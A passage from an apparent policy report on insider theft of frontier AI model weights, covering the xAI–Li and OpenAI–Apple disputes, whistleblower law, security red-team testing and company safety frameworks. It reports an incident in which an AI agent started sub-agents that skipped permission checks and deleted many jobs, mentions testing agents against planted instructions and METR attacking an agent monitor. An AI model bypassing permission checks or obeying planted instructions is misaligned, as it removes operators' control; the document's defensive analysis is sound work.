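Elon Musk's AI company xAI has accused a former engineer of almost exactly this sequence. Xuechen Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped to train its model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) sets out the company's version of events:

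- **25 July 2025:** Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He renamed and compressed them first, and deleted his browser history and system logs. The same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares.
- **28 July:** He resigned, having accepted a job at OpenAI.
- **1 August:** On his last day he signed a certificate that he had returned all company documents.
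- **11 August:** xAI found the copying during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect and prevent such transfers. It emailed him a demand for the files, and he changed the password of the main account that held them.
- **14 and 15 August:** With his lawyer present, he admitted taking files and covering his tracks, and gave xAI a handwritten statement.
- **18 August:** He signed an agreement to let experts search his devices and accounts. xAI then discovered that the new password was missing and that he had left out other accounts.

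xAI's lawyers wrote this account, and part of it is in dispute. OpenAI says it made the offer on 28 July and that Li accepted by 1 August, so he may not have had the job when he resigned. Lawyers for xAI later alleged that he had uploaded all of Grok's source code. The complaint lists model weights among xAI's trade secrets but doesn't specifically accuse him of taking them.

By this account, the software recorded the transfer without stopping it, and nobody read the record for 17 days. A review on the day Li resigned could have found the copying four days before he left. xAI says it relied on his signed certificate and let him leave without further investigation. Such a certificate helps a company sue afterwards, but it doesn't replace checking the logs. The demand letter also gave Li a chance to lock the account before anyone had secured it. xAI could have asked a court for an emergency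 order first, though the court might have refused.

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room on 27 August, the day before xAI sued him, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. On 2 September, 22 days after xAI found the copying, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days, supply the passwords and list everywhere he had kept xAI's information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that the material was gone.

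The criminal investigation complicated this. Li argued that naming his devices and accounts would help prosecutors, and the Fifth Amendment protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer conceded that an order would be issued but raised this concern about its terms. A week later, Lin ruled that Li had to attend questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions.

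OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited Li and others to obtain xAI's secrets. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied code to a personal device with AirDrop, Apple's short-range wireless file transfer, a method that would bypass a limit on network traffic. OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted any such material before joining.

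Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again, then dismissed it permanently on 15 June. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in a presentation during recruitment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She reasoned that asking a candidate to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The ruling ended xAI's claims against OpenAI but did not decide its separate suit against Li.

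### OpenAI's claim about a returning Apple employee

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees, and io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had acquired. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* describes the alleged scheme as a coordinated effort to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. OpenAI denies the allegation.

On 14 October OpenAI told the court about someone who had moved the other way, returning to Apple after six months at OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) quotes both sides' filings. OpenAI alleges he sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day. The files allegedly included detailed images, manufacturing data and supplier information. OpenAI also claims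 he presented its plans to senior Apple executives.

Apple replied the same day that, as of 12 October, it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026), Apple's lawyers said that the phone numbers OpenAI had identified didn't match the one the former employee used for work at Apple, and that Apple knew nothing of the alleged presentation. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026) reports that Apple also says it has rules to stop new employees from using a former employer's secrets. The court had made no findings on either side's claims at the time of filing.

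Both companies could be right about the files, since documents in a personal account may never have reached Apple's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the transfers from a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit. If so, any review OpenAI ran when he left missed a hundred files sent to personal accounts, including some sent on the day it should have been checking most closely.

The hiring company needs protection too. It can tell recruits in writing not to bring anything from their former employer, ask them to confirm that they haven't, and bar interviewers from asking about unpublished work. If a new colleague arrives with a former employer's files, the company should isolate them, keep engineers from looking at them, and call its lawyers.

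### What trade-secret law can recover

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue over information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the company took reasonable measures to protect it. Access limits and exit procedures therefore also matter in court. A judge can order the return or deletion of files, restrict how someone uses them, and award the owner's losses and the thief's gains. For wilful and malicious theft, the judge can add up to twice that amount. In extraordinary cases, a court can have officers seize the material before the suspect knows about the lawsuit. Criminal theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per count.

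This works best when the court acts within days, there are few copies, and the person who has them lives where it can enforce its orders. Even then, nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Money doesn't make up for the loss either. The $7 million that Li allegedly made from his shares would cover less than a tenth of the reported training cost of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Suing the company that benefits is even harder. In California, the owner of a secret has to show that the new employer acquired, disclosed or used it. Beck Reed Riden explains that possessing the secret is not enough for liability, and that a court won't assume an employee will inevitably use what they know in a similar job. In xAI's case, the order that kept Li out of OpenAI also removed any basis for arguing that OpenAI had used his files. xAI was still right to seek the order, because preventing the files from being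 used is worth more than being able to sue over their use.

Use of a training method is especially hard to prove, because it may leave no visible trace in the finished model. Courts have accepted indirect evidence. In a 2019 case involving the self-driving car company WeRide, a rival demonstrated advanced abilities ten weeks after a WeRide employee had left, and an expert testified that no one could have developed them independently in that time. AI companies improve so quickly that a sudden advance by one of them is weaker evidence. Copied weights would be easier to recognise, since the numbers would match, but the owner would first have to obtain the thief's copy.

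If the thief posts the weights online, a court can punish the thief but can't make the model secret again. If a foreign government has the weights, an American court order may have no effect. In July 2026 the United States dropped its case against the Pangang Group companies a week into the trial, without explanation. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, they were the first firms owned by the Chinese state to face charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

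### The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner

A company can use the same powers to catch thieves and silence critics. In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very capable AI. Journalists reported at the time that the company suspected him of leaking.

He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. After a security incident, he had sent some board members a memo that called the company's protection against foreign theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". He said that personnel staff gave him a warning over the memo and, when he was dismissed, told him it was a major reason. He said the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI considered a line about its planning for such AI by 2027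 or 2028 confidential, but he said the company had already discussed that timing in public.

OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with how he described its security. The newspaper also reported that in early 2023 an intruder got into the company's internal messaging and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, and that OpenAI did not announce the breach publicly.

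Outsiders can't determine why he lost his job, because the internal records aren't public. A company may reasonably punish someone for giving confidential material to outsiders, even friendly ones. It has no good reason to punish someone for warning its own board, and a security team should want more such warnings. If the same person does both within months, firing them for the disclosure will look like revenge for the warning unless the company can show that it treated similar disclosures by other people the same way.

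In June 2026 the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI, claiming that it had fired him for repeatedly raising safety and bias concerns about Grok (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). He alleges that the company's leaders targeted him because he tried to set guardrails (Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026).

### What SB 53 protects

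California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

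Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Security complaints can qualify because the act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. A covered employee who reports that the company is ignoring its framework is therefore reporting a violation of the act.

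The act doesn't protect contractors, most ordinary engineers, or anyone who goes to a journalist or an outside researcher. If it had applied in 2024, it might have covered Aschenbrenner's memo, depending on his duties and on whether board members counted as people with authority over him. It would not have covered the document he sent to the three researchers.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. That immunity doesn't cover breaking into files the person had no permission to open.

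### Investigating leaks without punishing lawful reports

A company that suspects a leak should specify the document, recipient and dates it is investigating before it considers who might be responsible. It can fairly ask who leaked a design to a competitor, but asking who has been criticising its safety work will lead investigators to people who have done nothing wrong.

Investigators who find an employee's message to a regulator, a personal lawyer or the internal reporting channel should stop reading and give it to an outside lawyer who is not involved in the case. The lawyer can decide whether the law protects the message and, if it does, keep it from the people who will decide on any punishment. Nobody the employee has complained about should choose the investigators or decide the outcome. The company should record the reasons for its decisions as it makes them, and how it handled similar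 cases in the past.

A dishonest employee who expects to be caught could send a regulator a complaint and then call any action against them retaliation. The company can still act on theft that it can prove independently, and it can keep the person on full pay but suspend their access to sensitive systems while an outside lawyer looks into the complaint. This will sometimes delay a justified dismissal by a few weeks, but the delay does little harm once the person can no longer copy anything.

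Security and whistleblowing conflict least over model weights, whose loss could do the most damage. A whistleblower may need to show a regulator a memo, a test result or an access log, but will almost never need to hand over weights. A company can therefore treat any unapproved copying of weights as an emergency, whoever does it, but hold off on punishing someone for taking a few documents until it knows where they went and why.

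## Testing the controls and judging whether they suffice

When an intern scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him, Google already had a check for mismatches between badge scans and logins. OpenAI had chosen package settings that would have stopped the TanStack malware, but two laptops hadn't received them. Having a control is therefore weak evidence that it works. A company can find such gaps before a thief does by having its own people try to get past each control and measuring the results.

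### Tests for each control

| Control | What the testers do | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying weights | A consenting employee tries to remove a dummy weight file | Time to detection and to containment; gigabytes that got out |
| Access lists | An auditor works out who can really read the weights, including through backups and administrator powers | People with real access for each name on the approved list |
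| Laptop settings | An auditor compares the asset register, the management system and the login records | Share of devices that comply |
| Response to lost devices | An employee gives a tester their laptop and reports it missing on a Friday evening | Minutes from the report until its sessions and credentials stop working |
| Account recovery | A tester phones the help desk, posing as a researcher who has lost a security key | Share of calls that end with access the rules forbid |
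| Office security | A tester without the right badge tries to enter a restricted room and leave a harmless marked box there | Rooms reached; hours until somebody finds the box |
| AI agents | A tester plants a harmless instruction in a file that an agent will read | Share of sessions in which the agent obeys |
| Departures | An auditor checks the accounts and keys of 50 people who left recently | Number that still work |

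The dummy file has the size and format of real weights but contains random numbers, so the company loses nothing if the test goes wrong. The heads of security and legal approve the exercise in writing, and the analysts who should catch it don't know about it. The employee who plays the thief needs a written promise that nobody will discipline them and the phone number of somebody who can stop the test if an analyst is about to call the police. Office testers carry a similar letter and don't force doors or threaten anyone. In the help-desk test, the tester impersonates a researcher who has agreed beforehand, and nobody reprimands a help-desk worker who falls for the call.

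The access audit often gives the most uncomfortable result. If the approved list has 20 names and the auditor finds 50 people who could read the weights, the company has been estimating its insider risk for the wrong group. Compliance figures can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose the management system reports that 1,900 of 2,000 laptops (95%) comply, but the login records show 2,060 different machines. The true share is then between about 92% and 95%, and the 60 laptops missing from the management system are more worrying than the 100 it lists as out of date.

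Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a control works. If the help desk handles 20 test calls correctly, it could still be failing one call in seven, because a help desk with that failure rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

A monitor that raises no alerts may also have been switched off. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that the setting which disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. A later search of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse. Sending a harmless test event through every monitored route each week, and checking that the alert arrives, would expose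 such a failure within days.

### One simulated theft, from result to repair

Suppose a company believes that no more than 1 megabit per second can leave its research network. To test this, a consenting engineer starts copying a one-terabyte dummy file to an outside account that the testers control.

| Time | What happens | Data out |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Copying starts, at 200 megabits per second | 0 |
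| 14:25 | Software raises an alert | 38 GB |
| 15:07 | The copy passes a tenth of the file | 100 GB |
| 15:40 | An analyst opens the alert | 150 GB |
| 16:10 | The analyst cuts off the account | 195 GB |

The time to detection is 25 minutes, and the time to containment is 130 minutes. On RAND's cautious assumption that a tenth of the file may be enough, the theft had succeeded by 15:07.

The company could respond faster or fix the limit. If analysts opened such an alert within 10 minutes and acted within another 10, about 68 GB would get out. If the limit had worked, only 1 GB would have got out in the full 130 minutes, so the team starts there. It discovers that another group built the engineer's cluster after the limit was introduced and never routed the cluster's traffic through the limited gateway. The team checks the company's other eleven clusters and finds two more with the same fault.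 It fixes all three and requires any new cluster to use the gateway before it opens.

Three weeks later, a different employee repeats the test. The limit works, but no alert arrives for three days because the software was set to detect fast transfers, and this one is slow. By then 32 GB have left. The team adds an alert for any account that sends more than 5 GB in total to an unfamiliar destination, which at this speed would go off after about 11 hours. A third test confirms that it does. If the company had stopped after the first repair, it would have recorded the problem as solved even though the repair had made the next theft harder to notice.

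This example covers one route. The testers should also try a removable drive, a copy to cloud storage and an AI agent.

### Who should do the testing

People who build a control tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, so it helps to have outsiders test it too. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to have outside specialists simulate insider threats, to place fake model weights as decoys, and to stage attempts to enter its offices (Anthropic, 2026). The company called these plans non-binding, and it doesn't appear to have published any results.

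Anthropic has published some evidence about a related control, the system that monitors its internal AI agents. In February and March 2026, a staff member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking this system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A separate incident exposed a gap in logging. An employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. An audit of which employees and agents were not logged could have found the gap before the incident.

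The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several members of their team work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests to AI developers. The recommendation may still be right, but this interest is a reason for a developer to ask for results it can check, such as the times and quantities above, instead of a general opinion on its security.

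### What the companies disclose

Outsiders rarely see test results, so they have to rely on what companies publish. A statement that only approved laptops can reach the model weights might be a promise, a description of current practice, or a fact that an outsider has verified. Company documents often mix promises with descriptions, and outside verification is rare.

The commitments below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025). Companies revise these documents often, so other versions may differ.

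| Company | What it promises or recommends | What it reports about its own controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3; to log critical AI development and search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and models | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights; only approved software runs on staff devices |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it | An insider-risk programme, egress controls and monitoring, in the August 2025 system card for GPT-5 |
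| Google DeepMind | Security at about SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, rising to SL4 for models that can automate AI research | Detailed papers on device checks and allowlisting, which cover Google as a whole and don't give the current position at DeepMind |
| Meta | Access for a core research team only, or for a small number of experts if a model is especially dangerous | Little about insiders or laptops |
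| xAI | Security that would stop a motivated thief without a state's backing | That it has already achieved this |

Anthropic is the most specific of the five about laptops. OpenAI's framework is brief but explicitly covers insiders, requiring safeguards to be "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external) and model misalignment ..." (quoted by Delaney and colleagues). xAI's claim is the hardest to believe, because it published its framework in the same month that xAI says it discovered Xuechen Li had copied its confidential files.

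None of the five companies appears to have published an outside test of whether an employee could take its weights. Some of the best outside evidence about any of them comes from court, where Google's security staff had to explain under oath why their software missed Ding's uploads. Such testimony is more credible than a policy document because companies don't choose what comes out in court, but it describes controls as they were in 2022 and 2023.

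*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover risk management in general, of which security is one part, and they measure what companies wrote down, so a company with excellent laptop security and a vague framework would score badly.

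Under Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. The policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of management, can also request a review, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. At least 200 employees see each report unredacted, so many people inside the company could challenge a false description of the controls.

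### Which insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The security standard is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, from stealing the model's weights.

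The policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, eight days before the protections took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The company's February 2026 risk report defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, it includes even an unskilled researcher who can request access. A skilled thief on the sales team who can't would be excluded only if a state had compromised them.

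Controls such as the two-party rule still apply to clumsy researchers, but because of the exclusion, the company doesn't claim that these controls would be enough to stop them.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected at the time that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could get the access in question. The exclusion is narrow if only a dozen can, but if most researchers can, the standard mainly covers people who would struggle to steal the weights anyway.

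A later criticism, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computers to Anthropic and run Claude in their own data centres. One answer is that anybody at those companies who can reach the relevant machines is a sophisticated insider and so falls outside the standard. That reading fits the definition, but it counts people whom Anthropic neither employs nor vets as insiders, which few readers of the policy would guess.

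In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained the exclusion by saying that stopping such insiders, or states with new kinds of attack, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it added that no frontier developer meets that bar. This is a good reason not to claim protection the company doesn't have, but a weaker defence of the timing, because Anthropic could have kept the old wording and reported that it fell short. Under the policy at the time, however, that would probably have meant holding back the model.

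RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 are also easy to confuse. Unlike SL3, ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access, so a system can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July 2026 version separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, fund ambitious security research projects, and reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI searches the logs of all critical development work for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff. It describes the goals in its public roadmap as ambitious but not as hard commitments.

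The recommendations for the industry go much further. Once AI can automate AI research, they call for security roughly equal to SL4 and for controls that prevent even insiders with the most access from using models to cause a catastrophe. Those controls would have to restrict the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. In its policy, it now acknowledges the insiders whom ASL-3 left out, but doesn't unconditionally promise to stop them.

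### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers insider theft of unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum standard for preventing such theft. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies only have to follow the plan they describe, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. Companies that break their framework face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies may redact details to protect their security but must keep the full version for five years. They must also report to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act has largely the same text.

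Under SB 53, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the act counts the theft of model weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a stolen copy of its model on a foreign server might therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signatories must state which attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. They must run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and guard against models that try to copy themselves out. They also give the EU's AI Office a description of all their security measures. The deadline for reporting a serious incident ranges from two to 15 days,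 and they must report a theft of weights within five days even if nobody was harmed.

The code binds only the companies that sign it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed still have to show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Neither regime gives the public much detail about insiders, since a description of the controls can help a thief plan. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies send regulators a confidential annex. It would include how many people have each kind of access, security violations, how many staff the insider programme had flagged, and the results of tests in which an insider has a foreign intelligence service's help. Companies could safely publish some of these figures. A thief would learn very little from knowing that 20 people can open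 the weights, or that a company contained its last five simulated thefts within an hour, but outsiders could use such numbers to compare companies and see whether they were improving.

### How secure the companies are now

Outside estimates put the leading companies between SL2 and SL3. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, depicted the leading American developer at SL2 and working towards SL3 in early 2026. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, speaking after the group began work in March 2025, gave about the same estimate for most real companies. Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that no frontier developer can stop sophisticated insiders is consistent with both estimates.

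These are informed judgements, but none is based on a published inspection. Rating a company at a single level also obscures uneven progress. Anthropic, for example, restricts staff laptops to approved software, which is an SL4 measure, even though its ASL-3 standard falls short of SL3 on insider threats.

### How much security is enough

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to start preparing for SL5 now, because the slowest parts take years. A company that waits until it has a model dangerous enough to justify those parts will start too late. Companies may also need government help, especially with vetting. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked partnerships between government and AI companies as the sixth most important security priority.

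Anthropic's August report gives reasons to expect the problem to grow. The company keeps adding data centres from suppliers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can respond. As developers make it harder to misuse a model or imitate it through its public interface, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

The first objection to moving so fast is competition. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop to add protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Google DeepMind likewise cautions that its recommended levels would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted similar ones. Deep vetting and isolated networks slow research, and a researcher who dislikes them can join a rival with fewer rules. Government help may also bring government control, as it did in June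 2026, when a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down two models.

The secret may not last long, either. Amodei estimates that American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, and the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* judges that one freely available model, GLM 5.3, is already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If so, it would make little sense to spend years building extremely strong security to protect Mythos 5.

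When a developer has only a short lead over its rivals, its weights are worth less, but its security also doesn't have to hold as long. Suppose rivals will match a model nine months after its developer finishes training it. A thief who copies the model after one month gets an eight-month lead over those rivals, while one who takes seven months gets only two. Delaying the theft by six months would thus protect three-quarters of what the company stood to lose.

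The argument from open models is also weaker for systems a company keeps to itself. Anthropic has an internal model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it doesn't plan to release. Rivals can't learn from such a model by querying it, so stealing it would give them something they couldn't get otherwise. If models like this come to do most of a company's research, a head start of a few months could be worth far more than it is today.

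Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how soon AI will automate AI research, which evidence about security can't settle. But a company can start the slow parts of SL5 before that question is settled. Designing a shielded building or agreeing on a vetting arrangement with the government costs far less than moving every researcher onto an isolated network, and it keeps that option open. The cheaper controls on staff and laptops make sense on either view because they also stop ordinary thieves.

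Anthropic's training delay is a recent example of a company giving up some development time for security. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese models.

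Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Both men can be right, because six weeks is a large part of one company's lead but a tiny part of the time Lifland thinks the world needs. Neither estimate covers how much harder the weights will be to steal in January. Anthropic could give outsiders some idea by running the same simulated theft before and after the delay and publishing how much of the weights file got out each time.
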